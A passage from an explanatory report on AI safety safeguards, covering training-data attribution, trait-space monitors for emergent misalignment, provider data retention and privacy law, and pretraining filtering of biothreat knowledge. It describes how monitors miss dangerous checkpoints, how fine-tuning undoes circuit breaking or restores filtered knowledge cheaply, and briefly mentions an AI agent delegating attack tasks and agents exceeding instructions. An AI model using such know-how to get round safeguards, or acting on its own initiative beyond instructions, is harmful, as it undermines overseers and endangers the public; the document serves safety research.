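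A developer who already has examples of unsafe answers can also use the method to filter data before training. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against a collection of unsafe answers, and removed the 20% that pushed a model most strongly towards such answers. They trained three small models on the rest and measured how often an automated attack got the models to give harmful answers. For comparison, they had an AI judge read the examples and remove the 20% that looked least safe.

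| Model | Attack success with all the data | After the AI judge's filter | After the gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The AI judge's filter made almost no difference, while the gradient filter helped every model and left most of their other abilities about the same. The gradient filter removed unusually many programming errors and arithmetic word problems. A sensible safety reviewer would not flag these, and the researchers don't claim to know whether they weaken safety. The models also remained easy to attack, so the gradient filter improves the training data but does not replace other safeguards.

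Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* describes a related problem with preference data, which marks the better of two answers. Training on preference data from either of two public datasets, Tulu 3 and Dolci, improved models' general performance but made them more likely to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced this problem to individual examples too.

Even when every example is bad, some do more damage than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were then misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples before training barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Choosing examples by influence therefore had a real effect, but not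 one large enough to make the file safe. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them.

Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what made an example influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but choosing examples by these qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence score. The most influential examples also differed from model to model, and for some datasets two models' rankings were negatively correlated. A person reading the file would therefore struggle to pick out the worst examples, and might need a different selection for each model. Scores did carry over between models for Reddy and colleagues, who calculated all their Tulu 3 scores with one very small model and found that the filter still helped three others.

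Tracing what a model learned back to specific training data is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training material. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) trained a small model to answer one nonsense word with another, then tried to identify which attempts had caused it to learn this response. Standard methods picked out relevant training steps more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without any reference to the nonsense words, worked about as well, because the methods were mostly detecting when the model had learned a lot. The results for individual attempts also changed from run to run.

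Gradient attribution requires the training data, the weights of a suitable model and examples of the behaviour being traced. According to *Traceprop* (2026), preparing for it normally takes one or two extra passes through the training data, which often take more computing than the fine-tuning. The paper proposes saving information that training already calculates and then discards. Reddy and colleagues needed about an hour on eight H100s, which are powerful AI processors, to score the whole of Tulu 3. At that speed, the tutoring company's 5,000 chats would take about 20 seconds, so computing time isn't the main obstacle for small files. But a company that rents a closed model can't calculate that model's gradients, so the provider would have to do it.

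### Watching traits during training

A developer can also check what a model is learning during training. Researchers do this with directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits, like the steering vector for liking cats. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to compare training data with these directions and flag suspicious datasets before training. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines trait directions with gradients to improve attribution.

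In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. They found each trait's direction, d, in much the same way as the cat vector, but they compared instructions to show the trait with instructions to do the opposite, and scaled the result to length 1.

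Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged its activity, h. The change in a trait since the start is

change = (h now − h at the start) · d

Suppose the activity has moved from (4, 2) to (3, 4), and the direction for harmlessness is (0.8, −0.6). The change is −1 × 0.8 + 2 × (−0.6) = −2, so the model has moved away from harmlessness. A statistical model then uses all seven changes to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers, and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6%.

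The researchers tested the monitor on four models with seven to nine billion parameters and three datasets that they hadn't used to set it up. They examined 468 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their test answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the others (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989. All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous.

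They also trained the models on dangerous and sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The sensible answers sometimes changed the models' internal activity a lot too, but the monitor missed only 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged only 0.9% of the safe ones.

These results are excellent, but the monitor mostly detects misalignment rather than predicting it. In the 24 dangerous runs on the three main datasets, the alarm came before the bad behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. A developer can still use the alarm to decide when to stop and question the model directly, which takes longer. Internal signals might also reveal things that the model's answers don't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a tool called CANARY, whose developer claims that harmful data leaves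 no visible trace in a model's output if it makes up less than 7.5% of the training file.

Monitoring a run takes little computing, but setting up the monitor takes much more. To set it up, Nghiem and colleagues did 48 training runs and had GPT-4o grade the models' answers at each of 624 checkpoints. The monitor also needs dangerous examples to learn from. When the researchers left out the datasets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, and when they left out the extreme sports data as well, it missed 68%.

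The monitor can fail on kinds of training that differ from the low-rank training used in the original tests. On runs that trained all the weights, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it missed all of them until the researchers set it up again with data from that model, after which it missed 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and setting it up again didn't fix that.

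## How much of a customer's data may a provider inspect?

A person or a program has to read a dataset to predict what a model will learn from it. When the data belongs to a customer, the provider may not be free to read all of it. A bank's fine-tuning file could contain account details, and a law firm's could contain confidential advice to clients.

The tutoring company's file contains 5,000 chats with pupils, many of them children. They were talking to a tutor, and most have probably never dealt with the model's provider. The provider receives all the chats at once and must keep them at least until training ends. A request to the finished model exposes much less, usually one pupil's question and the conversation around it. But the model gives 100,000 answers a day, so a provider that kept them all would have three million after 30 days. Output moderation can therefore expose more people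 than training-data screening.

### Scanning, storing and reading

The least intrusive kind of inspection is an automatic scan that keeps nothing. Such a scan is enough for hash matching and for classifiers that check each request or answer as it passes. According to OpenAI's data terms as of November 2026, its public moderation tool keeps neither the text it checks nor a monitoring log.

An automated scan that keeps no copy of the data can detect more in a training file than in a model's outputs, because the whole file is available at once. For example, software could compare the courses recommended to pupils with different surnames, report the result and delete its working copy. A model in use produces its answers over weeks, and software that deletes each answer after scanning it can't compare them.

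A provider might only need to keep a running count of each account's suspicious requests, without storing their text. Suppose a filter flags 1% of ordinary requests as mildly suspicious. An account that sends 300 requests a month would have about three flagged by chance, so an account with 30 would stand out, even if none of the 30 was worth blocking. However, the count wouldn't show whether the account belonged to a criminal or a security tester. Without the text, the provider also couldn't search past requests for a kind of misuse that nobody had thought of when they came in.

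Storing the text for a fixed period lets a provider look for misuse across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that may show up only at that scale. The length of the period limits how much of a slow project the provider can see at once. If someone takes one step of a ten-step project every ten days, a 30-day record never contains more than four of the steps.

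Finally, employees can read the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that automated review is improving, but a person still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives.

### The dispute over 30 days

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

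Anthropic argued that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Some of it involves stolen login details, so the customer is a victim and may not know anything is wrong. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Stored records can also reveal an agent that exceeds its instructions on its own initiative.

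Anthropic says that its business customers generally understood this, but that many in regulated industries still found the models difficult to use. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own clients and update its contracts. Some rules also restrict who may see certain material, such as drug-safety reports or privileged legal advice.

A broader privacy objection is that thieves can steal stored text and courts can demand it, even though nearly everyone whose words are stored has done nothing wrong. If one account in 10,000 is misusing the model, the provider keeps the conversations of 9,999 others to find it.

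It is hard to say how much the 30-day retention improved safety. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, but not how many cases it could have found only with stored text. Zhang, Xia and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that reviewing conversations afterward exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. That supports keeping records for review, but it doesn't show that the provider must keep them itself.

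On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. If the software finds something, OpenAI receives a label with the type and severity of the activity, and the customer receives the full alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the system with Anthropic's data-logging requirement.

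Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls this a reversal, less than three months after the data retention policy began. The system entered public beta in November. It analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Its alerts go to the customer's security team and contain no prompts or responses.

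That works well when a thief is using a bank's account, because the bank wants to stop the thief, but it would work badly if the customer were the attacker. With its label, OpenAI at least has grounds to act against such a customer. Anthropic still runs its live filters, and the customers it developed the system with are mostly large, well-known businesses, which probably reduces the risk.

The customer also takes on new work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia similarly argues that zero retention in OpenAI's system moves the burden of investigation without removing it. Gogia adds that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some data.

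### What a provider can't measure without reading

Suppose again that a screen flags 139 of the tutoring company's chats, and 40 of them contain insults. To calculate the screen's precision, someone has to read all 139. To calculate its detection rate, someone also has to find the ten insulting chats it missed among the 4,861 it passed. A random sample of 500 passed chats would contain about one of them. Measuring the detection rate therefore requires reading many more innocent pupils' chats than measuring precision does.

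A provider can test its screen on public or artificial data instead of the customer's. But moderation tools such as Llama Guard 2 do far better on some datasets than on others, so a good result on public data is weak evidence that the screen will work on a bank's private files.

Microsoft acknowledges in its Azure documentation that detection of abuse "may be less accurate" when a customer has an exemption and nobody at Microsoft reviews the content, but it doesn't say how much less accurate.

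Appeals are difficult for the same reason. OpenAI's general appeals process lets users supply additional information, which the company may consider. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff can't see the flagged text unless the customer chooses to share it.

The customers who share their prompts will not be typical of those who receive warnings. Suppose 100 customers receive warnings and 40 are innocent. If 30 innocent customers and only 5 guilty ones share their prompts, OpenAI sees 35 cases, of which 30 (86%) are false alarms, although the true rate is 40%. OpenAI might then loosen a filter that was working reasonably well. Even an innocent hospital can't appeal effectively if it isn't allowed to share its patients' records.

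### The terms in late 2026

OpenAI keeps a customer's fine-tuning files and jobs until the customer deletes them, and keeps its monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Customers can set a file to expire automatically. They can't fine-tune under zero data retention, and OpenAI's newer privacy arrangements don't cover fine-tuning either.

If the tutoring company deletes its file after training, the pupils' chats are safer. But if a teacher notices months later that the model steers pupils differently depending on their surnames, the provider no longer has the file that would help explain why.

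The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic treat business customers' prompts and outputs.

| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | When the provider's staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | When enforcing its policies |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nowhere after processing | Never |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage | Only if the customer shares it |
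| OpenAI, Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | When a classifier flags it |
| Anthropic's strongest models, default | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Through controlled access, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's storage, if it chooses | Never, if the customer chooses fully automated review |

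All five of OpenAI's arrangements have an exception for images. The company scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags, so that a person can check them.

"Zero" is also slightly misleading, because OpenAI may keep an encrypted form of a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours to save computation when a customer repeats part of it. More importantly, the exemption is conditional. With written notice, OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers. It can then move those customers to Private Retention or, when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, to Safety Retention.

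OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps the customer's text out of the monitoring logs but lets some features store it for other reasons. For instance, OpenAI's main service for developers stores responses for at least 30 days by default. A customer that wants stored responses but doesn't want its text in the monitoring logs might prefer this option.

Anthropic's 30-day rule applies only to the models it lists in *Covered Models*, the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2. Customers with zero data retention can keep it for older models. Some can also use it with Fable for internal applications until they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. When Anthropic holds the text, only a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

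By default, Microsoft uses both software and employees to check prompts and outputs on Azure for abuse. Customers who work closely with the company, called "managed" customers, may apply to change this, as Microsoft recognises that some customers don't have the right to let it store and read their text. For fine-tuning, customers upload their data to storage in Azure. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* said in 2024 that customers could delete this data at any time and that Microsoft didn't use it to train its base models.

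Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and customers there must also turn on data retention to use the strongest models under the standard terms. A June discussion on Hacker News included Amazon's warning that retained data would leave its "security boundary", but according to Anthropic's current page, the data stays with Amazon or Google. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, those two companies also run the monitoring for the versions of Claude they manage, so the text never leaves their environments. Anthropic plans to add Microsoft's cloud.

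These protections are mainly for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention. A pupil who asks about a medical problem on a consumer plan therefore has less protection from inspection than a bank employee who asks for help with a spreadsheet on a covered business account.

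### What the law restricts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data for the controller. If the tutoring company operates in the EU, it is the controller of its pupils' chats, and the provider that fine-tunes a model on them is normally a processor. Article 28 allows a processor to use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, under a contract such as OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024).

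Screening may fall on either side of this division, depending on who chooses its purpose. If the tutoring company asks the provider to check the file for insults, the provider is following instructions. If the provider checks it to enforce its own usage policies, it is arguably choosing the purpose itself. Under Article 28, a processor that does this counts as a controller, so the provider would need its own legal ground for the check. That ground would most likely be its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of the people in the data, particularly if they are children.

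Article 5 also requires an organisation to collect personal data for specific purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. The pupils' chats were for tutoring, so the company needs to justify using them for fine-tuning, and also screening them for misuse. An organisation must also use no more data than it needs and keep it no longer than it needs to. A provider could reasonably argue in June that it had to hold 30 days of text to detect attacks. That argument is harder to make if monitoring works equally well on text the customer holds.

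The GDPR does not prohibit employees from reading a flagged chat. It requires companies to keep personal data secure, which is a reason to monitor for stolen passwords.

In the United States, the main health-privacy law, HIPAA, requires a hospital to sign a "business associate agreement" with any company that handles patients' records for it. The agreement must limit what the company does with the records and, where feasible, require it to return or destroy them when the contract ends, but it may allow the company to store them until then. OpenAI lets hospitals with such an agreement send patient data to eligible services under Private Retention or Safety Retention, though it keeps some of the text. HIPAA doesn't cover the tutoring company, even if a pupil mentions an illness in a chat.

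The EU's rules on scanning for child abuse material are only an analogy for most AI providers. EU law protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, but a 2021 regulation made a temporary exception for messaging and webmail services that voluntarily scan for this material. A 2024 amendment set the exception to end on 3 April 2026. The exception concerns messages between people, so it doesn't cover a request from the tutoring company's software to a model, whether or not legislators renew it. It is still an interesting precedent because legislators let services inspect private messages only for one very serious kind of harm and only for a limited time.

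American law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, but it doesn't require them to search for it. The reporting requirement is why OpenAI's promise of zero retention has an exception for flagged images.

For many customers, other confidentiality duties matter at least as much as data-protection law. A bank can't let a stranger read a merger plan, even if the plan contains no personal data that anyone would worry about.

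### Checking text inside sealed hardware

Even when the customer controls the storage, the provider's software has to read the text to check it. The customer still has to trust that the software does only what the provider promises.

Some processors can provide stronger evidence. They keep a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator can't easily read them. The processor also calculates a hash of the program and signs it, producing a proof called "remote attestation". The customer checks that the hash matches the agreed screening program's and, if it does, releases the key to its data. The program then checks the data and sends out only a result.

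In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that such methods can give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists several unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a problem because any change to the program changes its hash. Each time Anthropic retrained a filter, as it did with its biology filter, every customer would have to approve the new version or trust someone else to do so. Incidents are a problem because engineers normally investigate a fault by looking at the data that caused it.

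The result can reveal something too. If a program can report eight types of activity at four levels of severity, it has 32 possible results, or five bits of information, which is too little to reconstruct a prompt. But a program that reported only whether a text discusses an unannounced merger would reveal a valuable secret with a single bit. The customer therefore needs to know what the program looks for as well as how much it reports.

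### Summaries that leave people out

Anthropic's Clio shows analysts what groups of users are doing without showing them individual conversations. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Clio hides groups that contain too few people, so an analyst might see "help with algebra homework" but not one pupil's questions. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

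This could also help with training files. A summary of the groups would probably show that 4,000 of the tutoring company's 5,000 chats mentioned chess.

The privacy protections would also hide some harms. Three chats about growing a pathogen might be too few to form a visible group, and a summary that left out the pupils' surnames would remove the information needed to discover that the staff steered pupils by surname.

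### Screening on the customer's own computers

A customer can also inspect its text before the provider receives it. The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* describes a feature that sends every prompt through the customer's own security server before it reaches Claude. The server can block a prompt if an employee has pasted in a client's account number. This protects the customer's secrets but does little to protect others from the customer, because the customer decides what to block.

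A provider could instead give customers its screening program to run themselves. For outputs, this would keep flagged text on the customer's computers. For fine-tuning on a hosted model, it would achieve less, because the provider needs the file for training anyway. The provider's staff would have no need to open the file, but the provider would still be storing 5,000 children's chats.

The provider would also have to trust the result. It could ask for a hash of the screened file and compare it with the hash of the file that arrives, to check that the customer hadn't swapped files. The hash wouldn't show that the customer had run the program honestly, so the provider might want sealed hardware on the customer's side too. A customer with a private copy of the program could also keep testing files until one passed, without the provider seeing the failed attempts.

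## Does leaving dangerous material out work better than blocking it later?

Privacy is less of an obstacle in pretraining, because the developer assembles the data itself and can generally read or delete any of it. The developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the documents that teach it. If this works, an attacker can't get much from the model even with a well-designed prompt, because it has little of that knowledge. But the developer has to find those documents among hundreds of millions of others without deleting too much useful science, and somebody may later teach the model the missing material.

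### Training without the documents

*Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested this by training several models from scratch. It targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are fairly harmless in themselves but overlap with what someone making biological weapons would need to know.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the target topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set. Second, a small classifier scores the remaining documents and discards those above a threshold. It should be able to tell a paper about modifying a virus from a news story that mentions pathogens. The classifier used about 0.83% of the computation needed to train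 the model, partly because it processed only one document in twelve.

However, the researchers mostly used keywords alone to filter the training data for the models they tested. For both filtered versions, they removed every document that the keyword search caught in the main pretraining data, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. They used the classifier for only one version, and only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The results therefore mostly show what a crude filter can do, while the 0.83% figure is for a more careful one.

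Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Measuring the models' knowledge was hard because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test, in which they measured the probability a model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

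On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, filtering reduced the score but removed less knowledge than circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the model that scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a harmful topic. Neither safeguard did much harm to the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

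The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude write false versions of the 24,453 documents behind the blocklist and mixed these into the last stage of training. This didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to use hints in the questions.

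### Teaching the model what it missed

Filtering did much better than circuit breaking when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This is probably because circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, where further training can uncover it. A customer such as the tutoring company could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

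Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing. The data costs much more: the datasets and tests used in *Deep Ignorance* cost over $200,000 to create. So filtering protects a model mainly from people who can't easily get the missing material.

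Maiwald and colleagues tested what happens when the material is available. They used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, but barely affected their performance on other proteins.

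But removing the sequences had uneven effects. Among the larger viral families in the test, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's drop in performance at predicting protein sequences, and for some other families the model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as before. Training on the removed sequences also restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47–79 for the largest model and less for smaller ones.

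The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. These results make that justification weak for biological models. It may be somewhat stronger for language models, since practical knowledge of how to make a weapon is probably harder to collect than a set of protein sequences.

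### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's training, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* showed this with an open-book exam. Claude wrote the questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, so that a non-expert could answer them easily with the abstract but not without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because they only had to find the relevant sentence and match it to an answer, a skill they could learn from documents on any subject.

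Circuit breaking worked better than filtering the training data when the prompt contained the dangerous facts, because it disrupts the model's processing of a topic whether the facts come from the weights or the prompt. The researchers therefore recommend using both. The combination also resisted some other attacks better than either safeguard alone, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the facts.

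How much this matters depends on what the model adds beyond search. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a person with a search tool could look up the same information without the model. That is reassuring when the person needs a single fact, but less so when an agent can read hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together. The models in the experiment were far too weak to test what such an agent could do.

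### Removing part of a page

Useful and dangerous text often appear in the same document. If a 1,000-token article about greenhouses contains a 30-token aside on disease, a filter that judges whole documents has to keep the aside or lose the other 970 tokens. Models can learn from such asides. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents.

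Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, judged each token instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. In one version of their method, the model trains to reduce

loss = Σ mᵢ × (−log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token after reading the previous ones, and mᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical tokens but gets no practice in predicting them. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model can't read them either.

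The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computation. Both gaps widened with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one generated the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" in reply to a user. Their results in other sciences and the humanities hardly changed, though token filtering slightly lowered their results in biology.

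The 7,000 measures how much medicine the model failed to learn, not how hard it is to teach the model medicine later. To measure the difficulty of reteaching, Rathi and Radford compared filtering with "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. In their largest models, restoring the missing ability took 13 times as much medical text after the stricter token filter as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Document filtering had a much larger advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and method, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

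In a related experiment published in August 2025, Anthropic researchers used a classifier to find and remove pretraining documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford cite both this experiment and *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering whole documents can suppress a model's knowledge of such weapons.

### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

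Instead of removing the dangerous text, a developer can let the model learn from it in one place and then delete that place. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of each layer of a model for biology. During training, they treated text in three ways:

- Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
- For some of the text labelled as something else, they switched the reserved weights off, so the model learned to manage without them.
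- The remaining text, whose label might be wrong, could change all the weights.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

This method is useful because it tolerates missed labels. Once the reserved weights hold most of the model's knowledge of biology, an unlabelled biology article tends to change those weights too, because the model uses them for the subject. The researchers measured this on a simpler task, removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, all of which the model would have learned from with an ordinary filter. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model.

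In the biology test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, their method left the model knowing less biology than filtering did, but it used training computation about 5% less efficiently. When retrained, a strictly filtered model and one trained with their method both took 350 steps to recover their knowledge of biology, while a model that had gone through unlearning took 50.

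These models are tiny, and Wikipedia's biology articles are much easier to label than dangerous knowledge scattered across the web. Leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but frontier models are thousands of times larger.

### The cost of labelling mistakes

A developer who wants to be sure of removing dangerous biology will also remove a lot of ordinary biology. Shilov and colleagues cite figures showing that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* detects 98% of the target documents, but that 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless. Their own strict filter removed Wikipedia's articles on biology, and also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment because some of these contained biology. The resulting model was noticeably worse at those subjects than one trained with a narrower filter.

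Standard tests can miss such losses. A model might keep its overall biology score and still be useless to someone developing a vaccine against a rare virus. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that removing so much data could change a model in ways that ordinary benchmarks don't measure, but says better classifiers should reduce the problem.

A filter can also miss documents it should remove. Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text helped, because it removed nearly all the medical text and still left enough other text for a large model to learn from. It also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

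It isn't clear whether larger models make missed documents more dangerous. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If 250 missed documents were enough to teach a dangerous skill, a developer with 10,000 such documents in its data would have to catch more than 97.5% of them, and one with 100,000 would have to catch more than 99.75%. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering with an imperfect classifier became more effective as models grew. Their largest model was still small, and they warn that a sufficiently capable one might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

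### Does a model need some bad data?

For some kinds of harm, filtering can backfire. In 2025, teams led by Pratyush Maini and Kenneth Li each reduced the toxic material in their models' training data, then gave the models safety training. *Deep Ignorance* reports that in both cases these models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on the toxic material. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. For instance, a tutoring model trained on very few insults might fail to notice when one pupil bullies another.

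This seems to conflict with the success of filtering in biology. *Deep Ignorance* attributes the discrepancy to the difference between knowledge and dispositions, since a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory procedure but not to be rude. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the experiments so far.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with the stricter token filter refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model trained with the document filter refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

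The researchers think the token-filtered model only had to learn to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. That is easier than recognising toxicity, which depends on how someone uses familiar words. But the filtered models were bad at telling one medical field from another, so it would be hard to train them to answer questions about neurology while refusing questions about infectious disease.

### Compared with a filter on the answers

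None of these studies tests pretraining filtering and output moderation on the same model and the same harm. *Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with circuit breaking, while Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, compare their methods with unlearning. All of these methods change the model itself. The studies report exam scores, prediction errors and amounts of retraining, whereas tests of output filters usually count successful attacks, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

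A fair test would compare four versions of one model: one with neither check, two with one check each, and one with both. The same people would attack all four, and experts would judge how useful the answers were. Until someone runs this test, any comparison has to rely on how the checks work.

Resistance to later training matters mostly when someone other than the developer controls the weights. An output filter that reads text is a separate program, so a customer can't remove it by fine-tuning a hosted model. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, is more vulnerable because fine-tuning may change that activity, and the provider might have to retrain the probe.

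If a developer publishes a model's weights, filtering is the only one of the two checks it can apply to every user. But someone with suitable data and some technical skill can retrain the models in these experiments to restore the missing knowledge for less than $100. Filtering is still worthwhile because it will stop some people and delay others, but a developer shouldn't release a model on the assumption that nobody will do this.

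Output moderation handles threats that nobody anticipated much better than data filtering does. A developer who learns of a new danger can write a new rule and retrain a small classifier, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its biology filter. To remove what a model has already learned from a document, the developer must train the model again or use unlearning, which is easy to reverse. But a developer that filtered broadly, removing most advanced virology for example, would also have removed the basis for some virology threats it hadn't thought of.

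It is also easier to give trusted users special access with an output filter. The developer can switch the filter off for a vaccine laboratory and leave it on for everyone else, as Anthropic does by offering one set of weights as both Mythos and Fable. A filtered model doesn't have the knowledge to give to anyone. There are several ways around this:

- *Deep Ignorance* suggests letting trusted users connect the filtered model to a restricted database, which takes advantage of its ability to use facts in the prompt.
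- Rathi and Radford suggest training the missing material back into a second copy, which they expect to take much less computation than starting again.
- With the method of Shilov and colleagues, the developer gets both versions from a single training run, one before the deletion and one after it.

The third option might give specialists the better model. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding knowledge after pretraining may work less well than including it from the beginning. But the developer would have to guard the complete version as carefully as any other dangerous model.

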